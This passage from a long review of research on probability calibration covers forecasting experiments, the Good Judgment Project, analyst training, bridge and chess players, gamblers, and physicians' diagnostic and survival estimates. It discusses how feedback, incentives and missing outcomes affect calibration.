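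Stone and Opel offer a different explanation, based on two experiments with opposite results. Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not stayed overconfident. Stankov and Crawford (1997) gave outcome feedback on a vocabulary test, and overconfidence went up, presumably because people felt they were doing well. Stone and Opel argue that outcome feedback corrects confidence only to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. The five practice questions did this efficiently, since a few wrong answers that felt certain are much more informative than a few wrong answers given with 70% confidence.

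Niu and Harvey's own experiments are a cleaner test of outcome feedback. Participants saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's rate, and gave the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true figure. In most earlier studies, people had forecast the same series repeatedly, so everyone had to see each outcome before making the next forecast. Niu and Harvey used a different country each time, which let them withhold the outcomes from a control group.

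In the first experiment, 87 people forecast inflation for 20 countries. One group learned the true rate after each of the first ten forecasts, and neither group received feedback on the last ten. People with feedback forecast inflation 0.22 percentage points too high on average, compared with 0.38 points for people without it. But feedback also increased random error, which cancelled the benefit, so the average size of the error was 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey think that surprise at the true rates made inflation seem more volatile than people had assumed, and that they scattered their later forecasts to match. Random error is easier to deal with than bias because it shrinks when several people's forecasts are averaged.

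People who got feedback were also less confident. On average, they gave their forecasts a 48% chance of being close enough, compared with 58% for people without feedback. Only about a quarter of the forecasts were close enough, so both groups were badly overconfident. The gap came mainly from the second half, when overconfidence rose from 29 points to 38 in the group without feedback but stayed at 24 in the feedback group. Learning the outcomes seems to have kept people from becoming surer with practice, without making them much less sure. Even the feedback group's Brier score, about 0.29, was worse than the score for always saying 50%.

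The second experiment's analysis included 388 people, who received feedback after every forecast, every second forecast, every fifth forecast, or never. Any feedback reduced over-forecasting, and two rounds reduced it as much as ten. Similarly, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the first round of feedback produced nearly all the improvement. Overconfidence fell by about 5 points, less than in the first experiment, and the effect was statistically clear only when Niu and Harvey compared everyone who had received feedback with everyone who had not.

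Some participants in the second experiment received summaries, such as a message that they had overestimated inflation by 0.52% on average. They became about 5 points more overconfident than participants who saw plain outcomes. The summaries were not calibration feedback, because they covered inflation forecasts and did not include how often participants' stated confidence was justified. The result suggests that a summary can make people feel they have learned something without correcting their confidence.

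Feedback taught people roughly how often they were right overall, but it did not help them tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Judging by Niu and Harvey's figures, both with and without feedback, average confidence was about the same for countries whose inflation was easy to predict as for those where it was hard.

### Three years of scored forecasts

The laboratory studies lasted hours or weeks, while the Good Judgment Project lasted years. It was one of five research teams in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, set up to improve predictions of world events. The questions had clear answers and fixed deadlines, such as whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344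 questions. The volunteers could revise a forecast at any time, and the project scored them and ranked them on leaderboards.

On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. That is an overconfidence of 2.1 points, which the paper's abstract gives as 3%. An earlier review had put the average in other studies at 9%. The project also assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability:

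| Condition | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly made people less sure, and working in teams mostly made them more accurate. Together they reduced overconfidence to about 1%. Among people who worked alone, training had a statistically clear effect on overconfidence, but there was no statistically clear evidence that untrained teams were less overconfident than untrained individuals.

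The training included warnings about overconfidence and a small amount of calibration feedback, from a test in which forecasters rated their confidence and saw their results. The rest, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, was closer to environmental feedback. Forecasters learned to look up how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. Perhaps for this reason, the training improved discrimination as well as calibration. In the middle weeks of the first year's longer questions, trained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.36, against 0.40 for untrained ones, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Nobody tested the parts of the training separately, so how much the calibration feedback contributed is unknown.

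The benefit lasted for the whole nine-month forecasting year, with no sign of fading. This is the best evidence here that gains can last, but forecasters could reread the training material whenever they liked and saw their scores throughout. We therefore learn how long calibration lasts when people keep getting reminders, but very little about what happens when the reminders stop.

The project is weaker evidence that feedback improves calibration than people sometimes suppose. Every forecaster received scores, so there was no comparison group without feedback. Forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that calibration was already good at the outset and should have improved over time if feedback and experience had been essential. They report in one place that calibration improved within a single year and in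 another that they found no such improvement.

Other features of the tournament may explain the good start. The forecasters were volunteers who chose which questions to answer, and 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate. They had to divide 100% among all possible outcomes, which discourages people from fixing on one. They also had little to gain from bold claims, unlike experts who are paid to appear on television.

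Two findings are reasons for caution about using such people as judges. When forecasters said they were 100% certain, which they did in 7.8% of their forecasts, they were right only 84% of the time. Their ratings of their own expertise on a question also had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated they were on it.

### Less confidence, or better-placed confidence

Training that makes people less sure will improve their calibration if they start out overconfident and harm it if they don't. Kelly and Mandel came across this problem partly by luck in their 2024 study, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They had 70 Canadian intelligence analysts take a commercial video course of three to four hours, with six practice tests and both outcome and calibration feedback.

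The course teaches analysts to check their confidence by imagining a choice between two bets that pay $1,000. One pays if the analyst's answer is right. The other pays with a probability equal to the analyst's stated confidence, decided by spinning a wheel. An analyst who says 80% but would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. Analysts also learn to assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

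The analysts answered questions about the populations of cities about a week before the course and again after it, usually within a few days. Each time, they judged 20 statements true or false, saying how confident they were, and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Averaged over both tests, they were overconfident in their ranges, which contained the right figure only about 56% of the time, and underconfident on the true-or-false questions, where their confidence was 12 points lower than their accuracy.

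After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, but on the true-or-false questions they became even more underconfident. Analysts who improved more on one set did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence in general without making them better at sensing when they were likely to be right.

The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice. The course may also have contributed, since it spends much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and a more balanced course might do better. But Stone and Opel's students also became slightly underconfident on the easy slides after calibration feedback, and Niu and Harvey's participants became less overconfident without learning which forecasts to trust. Since the results were similar across three quite different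 tasks, I think a general drop in confidence is the most likely effect of a short course of feedback.

That extra caution makes a debate judge less likely to reward a false argument strongly, but a judge who has learned to say 60% about everything will rarely reward a true one strongly either.

### Whether feedback has to be rapid and unambiguous

The evidence favours calibration feedback for correcting overconfidence, with some exceptions. Sharp and colleagues (1988) found that feedback on people's own performance improved their discrimination but did not change their calibration. Stone and Opel attributed this to the experiment's design, which let people skip questions. Du and colleagues (2012), cited by Kelly and Mandel, found that adding calibration feedback to outcome feedback did no better than outcome feedback alone. People need environmental feedback to tell true claims from false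 ones, but on its own it can make them more overconfident.

The standard account credits good calibration to rapid, unambiguous feedback. None of these experiments varied how long people waited for a result, so they cannot show that speed itself matters. Benson and Önkal's participants waited a week, and questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 114 days on average. Speed probably helps mostly because results accumulate sooner. The need for clear results is better supported, because nobody can draw a calibration curve without agreeing on which claims were true, as the confusion over traces of rain at Hartford showed.

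Outcome feedback shows people the results but does not compare them with the probabilities they gave. Keren's participants got quick, clear answers and did not improve. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved as soon as someone had made the comparison for them. Weather forecasters also have someone who scores their probabilities, though the usual explanation of their calibration tends to omit this.

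A single session of calibration feedback also takes little time, and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's two-minute briefing improved the judgements of national security officials. It is much less clear how long such gains last without further reminders. Stone and Opel retested their students within the same two-hour session, Niu and Harvey's second set of forecasts came directly after the first, and half of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their second test within about a day of finishing the course.

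## Similar cases and skill: bridge players

Expert bridge players are the other group usually credited with good calibration. They are more useful than weather forecasters for testing the feedback premise because amateurs play the same game and learn the result of each deal just as quickly and clearly, within minutes of the bidding. If quick, clear feedback were enough, both groups should be well calibrated.

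### Why bidding requires a probability

Four people play bridge in two partnerships. Each player holds 13 cards that the others cannot see, and the play consists of 13 rounds, or "tricks", each won by one side. Before the play, the two sides bid in an auction by naming how many tricks they will take. The highest bid becomes the contract, a promise to take at least that many. One member of the side that wins the auction, the declarer, plays both partners' cards, while the other, the dummy, sits out. Their opponents, the defenders, try to make the contract fail.

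Larger contracts earn more points but fail more often, so a good bid depends on the probability of success. Suppose a pair with strong spades is sure of nine tricks and may take a tenth. Under the lower of the game's two scales of bonuses and penalties, a nine-trick contract earns 140 points, or 170 if they take ten. A ten-trick contract earns 420 points if they succeed and loses 50 if they fall one short. Compared with bidding nine, bidding ten gains 250 points if they take the tenth trick and loses 190 if they do not, so it is the better bid if the chance of the tenth trick is above 190/440, or about 43%.

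The defenders can "double" the contract, which raises the penalty if it fails and the reward if it succeeds. In this example, doubling gains them 50 points if the declarer falls one trick short and loses them 170 if the contract succeeds, so they should double only if they are at least 77% sure of beating it.

Players weigh such odds throughout a tournament, but according to *Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022), they rarely make these forecasts explicitly and never say them aloud before the play is over.

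### Experts and amateurs

In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, Keren (1987) asked players to state, after the bidding on each deal, the probability that the declarer would make the contract. Reviews of expert judgement cite the study as evidence that professional bridge players are well calibrated, while work on overconfidence cites it when listing bridge players among the people affected. These readings could both be right if stronger and weaker players differ in calibration. Krawczyk and Wilamowski later asked amateurs the same question and found them poorly calibrated overall.

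Studies like these provide less information than their number of estimates suggests. If all four players at a table judge each contract, 400 estimates cover only 100 contracts, and chance alone could easily shift the share of successful contracts by 4 or 5 percentage points.

Experts also play with and against other experts, who mostly play correctly, while an amateur's contract can succeed because a defender blunders or fail because the declarer does. Bidders cannot foresee these mistakes, so the amateurs may have had the harder forecasting task.

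### What has to be tuned

Keren used the bridge results to argue that people need related items, or similar cases, as well as feedback and practice to become well calibrated. Every bridge deal is different, but players always face the same question after the bidding and reason their way to the answer in much the same way. General-knowledge questions are not related in this way, so learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia does not help someone say which river is the longest in Europe.

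He argues that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a person also has to tune both their model of the situation and how they translate that model into a number.

A bridge player can misjudge a contract's chance by using an incomplete model of the hand or by translating a good model badly into a probability. Suppose a contract succeeds only if a particular opponent holds the king of hearts, which has a chance of about 50%, and the opponents' five spades are divided three and two, which happens about 68% of the time. The contract's chance is roughly 0.5 × 0.68, or 34%. A player who notices only the heart problem will say 50%, because their model leaves out the spades. Another player may have the right model, which includes both problems, but translate it badly, feeling that the contract is doubtful and writing 10%.

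This division resembles the one between environmental feedback, which can improve the model, and calibration feedback, which can improve the translation. In Keren's theory, a person with a poor model cannot learn a reliable translation. If a player feels equally doubtful about contracts that succeed 10% of the time and contracts that succeed 60% of the time, any number attached to that feeling will be right only while the mix of the two stays the same.

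The theory also explains why results from actual play can leave a bad translation uncorrected. In the scoring example, a player should bid the ten-trick contract whenever its chance is above 43%. Someone who calls it certain when its real chance is 75% still makes the right bid and gains points in the long run. A wrong probability loses points only when it leads to a wrong decision. An amateur can therefore play for years, see thousands of clear results, and never be penalized for saying 100%, mainly because players don't have to state a probability.

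### The Warsaw tournaments

Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the study with amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw in 2019 and also tested the effect of paying players for accuracy. They asked all four players, including the dummy and the two defenders, to privately write down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. Players did this after the bidding and, if possible, before anyone played a card, so each could use only their own hand and the bidding.

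The 190 players each forecast about 12 of the 27 deals in a tournament, and their 2,318 forecasts averaged 69%. Contracts that they thought more likely did succeed more often, but the amateurs' calibration curve was much too flat. Declarers made only about 75% of the contracts that players called certain or almost certain, and about 40% of those called impossible or very unlikely. The amateurs were thus overconfident at both ends of the scale, so their errors would partly cancel in an average.

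Declarers, dummies and defenders in Warsaw made very similar forecasts, so the study found no sign that wishful thinking or an exaggerated belief in one's own play caused the errors. The declarer and dummy want the contract to succeed and the defenders want it to fail, so wishful thinking should have made both the declarer and the dummy more optimistic than the defenders. Exaggerated belief in one's own play should have made only the declarer more optimistic, because the declarer has the most control over the result and the dummy has none. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that players may hedge against disappointment, since a declarer feels worse about losing a contract after calling it very likely to succeed. It is also possible that hope has little effect on the forecasts and the amateurs simply cannot tell from 13 cards and a few bids how a deal will turn out.

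Forecasts were no more accurate when payment depended on accuracy. At two tournaments, three players drawn at random each received 100 zloty (about 23 euros) regardless of their forecasts. At the other two, three players drawn at random each received up to 200 zloty, depending on the Brier score of their forecasts.

The incentive was very weak. Each of the paid tournaments had about 40 participants, so a player had less than one chance in ten of being drawn. If the prize rose in proportion to the Brier score, a player who made a considerable improvement of 0.05 in that score would have won 10 zloty more if drawn, an expected gain of less than 1 zloty. The researchers told the players only that the prize would depend on accuracy. Everyone at a tournament was in the same condition, so the comparison is between two pairs of tournaments with different deals. Krawczyk and Wilamowski conclude that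 the poor calibration probably reflects limits of ability, but they grant that the payments may have been too small or that the players were already trying.

The only factor clearly associated with forecast error was the number of overtricks (tricks won beyond what the contract required), which the researchers used to measure how easy the contract was. But only successful contracts have overtricks, so this measure partly contains the result it is meant to account for and does little to explain why amateurs go wrong.

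On a final questionnaire, the players reported how many years they had played in tournaments, how many hours a week they spent on bridge and how good they thought they were. Those answers could have shown whether more experienced or stronger players were better calibrated, but the published analysis does not use them.

### Forecasts about oneself

Bridge players are also overconfident about how well they will do. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) followed players at a local bridge club for two months. They predicted their result before each session and afterwards received accurate feedback on their predictions. Their predictions stayed too high throughout the study, even though they knew how their skill compared with the others' and remembered their past results without bias. The weaker players' predictions were the furthest off.

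People can know their average result and still expect to beat it today, and they can go on doing so for a long time. Simons calls this a form of irrational optimism. His study counts against the view that showing people their prediction errors will always correct them. The players received prompt feedback on the predictions themselves, which is more than most bridge players get. However, they were predicting their own performance, in which they had a personal stake, whereas the Warsaw players forecast single contracts and showed little sign of favouring their own side.

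Chess gives a similar result on a larger scale. Tournament players have an Elo rating, a public number that rises and falls with their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they claimed an ability 89 points above their rating. A player 89 points stronger than an opponent would be expected to win about 62% of the game points against them.

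Some of these chess players may have been improving, with ratings that had not caught up, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated were accurate. This looks like the pattern among bridge players, but the chess players were rating their own ability rather than putting probabilities on claims. Part of the pattern may also be statistical, because a rating is an imperfect measure of skill. Some people with very low ratings have had bad luck, and their own estimates will look too high even if they are right.

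### Dealers, bookmakers and poker players

Other gambling professionals get quick results on similar cases, so they should help show what else affects calibration. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, found that the dealers were no better calibrated than lay people. The dealers met every condition in the theory Keren published two years later, except perhaps practice, since they had never had to forecast a hand.

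Blackjack players have to make decisions, yet even they can do well with false probabilities. The study *A heuristic based on transparently false likelihoods improves gamblers expected value* drew on a year and a half of fieldwork among players and on interviews about how they would play each hand. Players used a rule based on odds they could easily see were wrong. The rule led to systematic errors, but these cost little, and players who used it had better expected returns. A familiar rule of this kind is to act as though the dealer's hidden card is worth ten, although fewer than a third of the cards in a pack are.

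A player who follows such a rule and wins more often has no reason to correct the probability behind it. Good results at the table are therefore weak evidence that a gambler's or a bridge champion's probabilities are accurate. Keren's evidence about experts is persuasive because he asked them for their probabilities.

Reviews of expert judgement often list racetrack bookmakers beside bridge players, citing a 2003 study by Bruce and Johnson that found the bookmakers well calibrated. Bookmakers have to publish odds, and one who offers 4 to 1 against a horse makes money in the long run only if horses at those odds win less than 20% of the time. But bookmakers also change their odds as bets arrive, so the final odds reflect the opinions of everyone who has bet. The bookmaker shouldn't get all the credit for their accuracy, just as a forecaster shouldn't get all the credit for the accuracy of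 computer guidance. Bookmakers who set poor odds also lose money and may go out of business, so researchers mostly study the better ones.

Results for poker are mixed. Liley and Rakow (2010), in *Probability estimation in poker*, described people's unaided estimates as "a qualified success". But Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, surveyed poker and chess players and found that both groups overestimated how they would place. The poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses, while the chess players' forecasts were somewhat informative, and stronger chess players made smaller errors.

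Luck affects poker more than chess, and poker players often know less about their opponents. This may explain why they could not predict where they would finish, but it doesn't explain why they guessed too high, because a player who knows nothing about the competition can still guess "about the middle" and be right on average.

### Why the experts do better

The bridge studies show that quick, clear results are not enough to produce good calibration. They provide much less evidence about what else contributes to the experts' calibration.

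Experts probably play more than amateurs, but that seems unlikely to fully explain their better calibration. An amateur who plays one 27-deal tournament a week sees about 1,400 deals a year, far more than the hundred or so results needed to notice that "certain" contracts fail about a quarter of the time. The chess players averaged almost two decades of tournament experience and still overrated themselves. Experience does not appear to correct people's probability estimates if they don't pay attention to those estimates.

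Skill is a better candidate, because someone who understands how a deal is likely to go has a better model of the situation in Keren's sense. But skill mostly improves discrimination, and Stone and Opel's experiment with slides showed that people can learn to sort cases better while remaining overconfident. When the Warsaw amateurs called contracts certain and a quarter of those contracts failed, the problem was partly in how they turned their judgments into probabilities. They could have corrected it by writing 75%, without getting better at bridge.

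Selection may account for part of the difference. Players who regularly overestimate their contracts bid too high and lose points, and some of them never reach the top tournaments, so the experts might have been cautious before they became experts. A single test of established players cannot distinguish people who learned to be calibrated from people who rose because they already were. Following beginners for several years would help, especially if researchers recorded their probability estimates from the start, including those of players who later quit.

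Experts may also be in the habit of thinking in odds. Serious players learn how often the missing cards in a suit divide evenly, and they discuss whether a contract that failed was still a good one. A player who says "it was a 70% contract and we were unlucky" is judging the contract separately from its result and practising putting a number on its chances. That habit could explain why experts learn more than amateurs do from thousands of deals about the accuracy of their own probability estimates. The evidence is only indirect, because no study here trained amateurs in the odds and then tested their calibration.

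Bridge could provide a better test than a comparison of separate studies. Duplicate tournaments use the same deals at every table, so researchers could show experts and amateurs the same hands and bidding and ask how likely each contract is to be made. That would remove differences in opponents and in the difficulty of the deals. If half the amateurs also recorded their estimates and results, the study would test whether comparing the two improves their calibration. Physicians may see as many similar cases as a bridge player sees deals, but they have even less practice at stating their beliefs as probabilities.

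## Late, missing and altered outcomes: clinicians

Much of the medical profession's reputation for poor calibration goes back to *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), in which physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that patients they were treating had pneumonia. Stone and Opel note that the physicians made their estimates after a physical examination.

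When the physicians put the probability of pneumonia at 90%, only 20% of the patients had it, according to Dawson (1995), in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, a physician's review of research on medical judgement. Popular accounts give different figures. *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives 88% and 20%, while The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a book that gives 90% and about 15%. In each version, the physicians' estimates were around 70 points too high. The amateur bridge players in Warsaw were wrong by about 25 points when they called a contract certain.

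The physicians could still distinguish patients who were more likely to have pneumonia from those who were less likely to. Their estimates reflected which symptoms were better signs of the disease, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly. The observed rate of pneumonia therefore rose with the stated probability, but much too slowly. Pneumonia must have been uncommon at the clinic, since only a fifth of even the patients given a 90% chance of it had it. This low base rate may account for much of the gap between the estimates and the outcomes.

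Dawson also describes a later paper in which the same two researchers found that physicians used abnormal findings but not normal ones when diagnosing pneumonia. A doctor who counts crackling in the lungs as evidence for pneumonia but ignores a normal temperature will tend to overestimate its probability. This finding fits poorly with the 1981 study, in which the physicians seemed to respond to absent symptoms as well as present ones. Dawson and a colleague also found poor calibration in a similar study of outpatients, so the overestimation was not limited to one clinic.

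### How results fail to reach the doctor

Doctors can usually confirm or rule out pneumonia with a chest X-ray, but a doctor in an outpatient clinic often never learns whether a patient had it. Dawson lists cost, ethics and practicality among the reasons doctors do not give every patient the definitive test.

Doctors sensibly test mostly the patients they already suspect of having a disease, so the tested patients are not a random sample. Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients to whom they had given a higher probability of pneumonia.

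Most people with a cough recover and do not report back to their doctor. If the doctor prescribed antibiotics, the recovery is equally consistent with pneumonia and with a viral infection that cleared up by itself. A patient whom the doctor wrongly reassured may get worse and go to an emergency department, and the first doctor may never hear about it. *When should a chest x-ray be used to evaluate acute-onset productive cough*, a guide for clinicians, reports that physicians' judgement detected only 33% of pneumonias, compared with 59% for symptom-scoring rules, so doctors can overestimate the chance of pneumonia and still miss most cases.

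A hypothetical example can show how far these gaps distort what a doctor learns. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with a cough in a year, 60 of whom have pneumonia. She gives 100 patients a 90% chance of having it, and 20 of them do. She gives the other 900 a 5% chance, and 40 of them do.

She prescribes antibiotics for all 100 patients in the first group but X-rays only 16, mostly the sickest. Twelve of the X-rays show pneumonia, so she was right about 75% of the patients she X-rayed. Another 24 patients return during the year about something else and tell her the antibiotics worked, and she hears nothing from the other 60. She counts the 24 as correct diagnoses too, so she appears to have been right about 36 of 40 patients, or 90%.

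Of the 40 patients with pneumonia in the second group, 25 recover without treatment, 12 go to another doctor or an emergency department, and 3 come back to her. So she knows of 3 missed cases among 900 patients.

| Her stated probability | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | True rate | Rate she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 5% | 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Everything she hears supports her 90% estimate, which is wrong by 70 points. Her 5% estimate is nearly right, but her experience suggests that it is much too high. If she learned from her results, she would keep the 90% and lower the 5%, making it less accurate.

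Faster results would not help her, because the problem is which patients she hears from. If she heard from the same 43 patients the next morning, she would draw the same conclusions. Calibration feedback based on her own records would not help either, and might do harm, because it would show her a perfect result at the top of the scale. She would need results for a random sample of her patients, or for all of them.

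Doctors also seldom write down a probability, and Keren thought their lack of practice at this was a handicap. Having no written estimate also makes it harder to learn from the results that do arrive, because doctors must rely on their memory of what they expected, and knowing the result changes that memory. Once people know that something happened, they tend to believe they would have thought it likely, an effect called hindsight bias. Dawson and colleagues found this bias at hospital conferences where doctors discuss a past case and then hear the correct diagnosis.

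Clinicians who learn all of their own patients' outcomes can still misjudge outcomes elsewhere. Surgeons almost always learn whether a patient died, yet Dawson reports a study in which surgeons' estimates of the death rate for all surgery at their hospital varied with their specialty. The average estimate from surgeons in specialties with high death rates, such as neurosurgery, was more than double that from surgeons in specialties with low death rates, such as plastic surgery. Most surgeons also thought that their own patients died less often than the hospital's surgical patients as a whole.

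### Predicting survival in intensive care

Intensive care avoids several of these problems. It is clear whether a patient left hospital alive, doctors usually find out within days or weeks, and few patients can go elsewhere unnoticed. If clear and fairly quick feedback produces good calibration, doctors should be better calibrated in intensive care than in outpatient clinics.

*Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (Winkler and Poses, 1993) studied survival estimates by four types of physician with different levels of experience. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced physicians scored best overall, mainly because they were better at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die. Averaging several physicians' estimates for the same patient improved both calibration and discrimination, although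 the best combination used only the two groups that did best individually.

Researchers can collect such estimates without much disruption. In *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?*, Poses and colleagues obtained survival estimates for 269 consecutive admissions from a junior doctor, a specialist in training and the senior physician on duty, all within 24 hours of each patient's arrival.

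Other research on intensive care is less favourable to the doctors. Dawson describes their discrimination as very good but their calibration as variable. Medical researchers often measure discrimination by the "ROC area", the chance that a doctor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition, or dies, than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Doctors predicting deaths in intensive care scored between 0.83 and 0.90.

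Dawson also reports how well physicians predicted whether seriously ill hospital patients would survive for two or six months. Discrimination was good, at 0.78, but the physicians tended to overestimate the number of deaths. They were more accurate when they were more confident, whereas many studies, medical and otherwise, have found little relationship between confidence and accuracy.

Good calibration in intensive care may partly reflect doctors' influence on outcomes. A doctor who thinks a patient will almost certainly die may advise the family to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. Suppose a doctor gives each of ten patients a 10% chance of survival, although four of them would have lived with full treatment. If all ten families agree to stop treatment, nobody survives. The doctor expected about one survivor and saw none, so the estimates look accurate even though they were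 far too low for patients given full treatment.

Treatment can also make a good estimate look bad, when a doctor rightly expects a patient to get worse and then prevents it. To score such an estimate fairly, an examiner would have to know whether the doctor was predicting the outcome with or without treatment. Survival estimates are easier to score partly because they are usually about patients who will receive treatment.

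Researchers still have trouble getting precise probabilities from doctors. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compares how well intensive-care specialists and a language model predict a dangerous loss of blood flow in the brain after an artery bursts. The specialists chose from ranges of probability, and the researchers replaced each range with a single representative value, so they treated the specialists' calibration as exploratory. The model produced probabilities that the researchers could score directly.

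### Written cases and test results

Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by giving doctors vignettes (written descriptions of patients). Doctors do badly on these, but the studies measure somewhat different things.

Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 physicians four cases, from easy to difficult. The People's Pharmacy's *Some Physicians Are Overconfident about Their Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that about half the physicians diagnosed the easy cases correctly, but only 6% got the most difficult one right, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct but are you right about being right* covers an earlier study of very difficult cases, in which participants were right only 40% of the time. The researchers measured confidence indirectly, with a four-point scale of how likely each participant was to ask for help. With such a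 scale, researchers can test whether people are more confident when they are right, but they cannot plot a calibration curve.

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Daniel Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners to read descriptions of four patients and estimate the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. (This is not the Morgan who compared doctors with rain forecasters.) One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with fever and a cough. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, 553 practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states answered every question, including 290 doctors in training and 202 attending (fully qualified) physicians. A panel of experts worked out the right answers from published research.

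All types of practitioner overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after testing. The attending physicians came closest to the evidence, but AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* shows how far off they still were:

| Condition and test result | Attending physicians' estimate | Estimate from research |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
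| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

Surveys like this test whether doctors know some published rates, which is not quite the same as testing their calibration. This one also covered only four patients, whom the doctors could not examine or question.

Doctors' overestimates are especially large when a disease is very rare. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* covers 414 doctors in Turkey who averaged about 17 years of professional experience. Before any test, their median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, compared with an evidence-based figure of 0.2%. For colorectal cancer it was 5%, compared with 0.06%. Part of the error may arise because people who think in round percentages have no natural way to express chances this small.

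Doctors' estimates can be much more accurate when the condition is more common. In *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, the median estimate of how often patients on ventilators develop pneumonia was 20%, compared with 16% in the evidence. Only 26% of recipients answered the survey, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

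Some of the errors are arithmetic errors. If a test gives the right answer for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it, and 25% of the people tested are ill, someone who tests positive has a 97% chance of having the disease. If only 1% are ill, the chance is 50%, because the many healthy people produce as many positive results as the few sick ones.

*Does Prevalence Matter to Physicians in Estimating Post-test Probability of Disease?* reports an experiment that randomly assigned physicians to six versions of a scenario, with different base rates or none. In every group, between 67% and 82% of physicians chose a probability of disease of 95% to 99.9% after a positive test, which was correct only when the base rate was 25%. The researchers estimated that about 9% knew how to work out the answer. This share did not vary with clinical experience, so practice and whatever feedback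 came with it had apparently not taught physicians the calculation.

Showing doctors the missing figures can quickly change their estimates. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis Jirovecii Pneumonia* includes interviews with 25 intensive-care physicians about how often this pneumonia occurs in patients with weak immune systems and failing lungs. They overestimated the rate by 16 percentage points before seeing the study's data and by 2 points afterwards. The five experts among them also overestimated it at first. The data were environmental feedback, and the improvement mainly shows that the doctors accepted figures they had just seen. Nobody tested whether they later gave better estimates for their own patients.

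### Belief, or the cost of missing a disease

Failing to treat pneumonia can be much worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. A doctor may say that a patient has a 90% chance of pneumonia because treatment is clearly the right choice, without believing that nine in ten such patients have it. Dawson calls this value-induced bias and cites two studies that found it inflated doctors' probability estimates.

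*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* applies this idea to Daniel Morgan's survey. The reanalysis estimates how many times worse doctors would have to consider missing a disease than treating a healthy person for their answers to make sense. The ratios were 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. Someone who accepts the pneumonia ratio should treat any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 15.8), or about 6%.

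Such a cost could enter a stated probability if the doctor multiplies the odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A 55% chance of pneumonia is odds of 1.22. Multiplying by 15.8 gives odds of 19.3, or a probability of 95%, which is what the attending physicians answered after a positive X-ray. The same multiplication turns a 6% chance of breast cancer into 52%, close to the physicians' answer of 50%.

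The close match is weak evidence because the ratios come from the survey answers. The same rule also fails for the negative X-ray, where it would turn a 14.5% chance of pneumonia into 73%, but the physicians said 50%. An earlier study of doctors' attitudes to over- and under-treating pneumonia is better support because it implies a ratio of 14.7 without using the survey.

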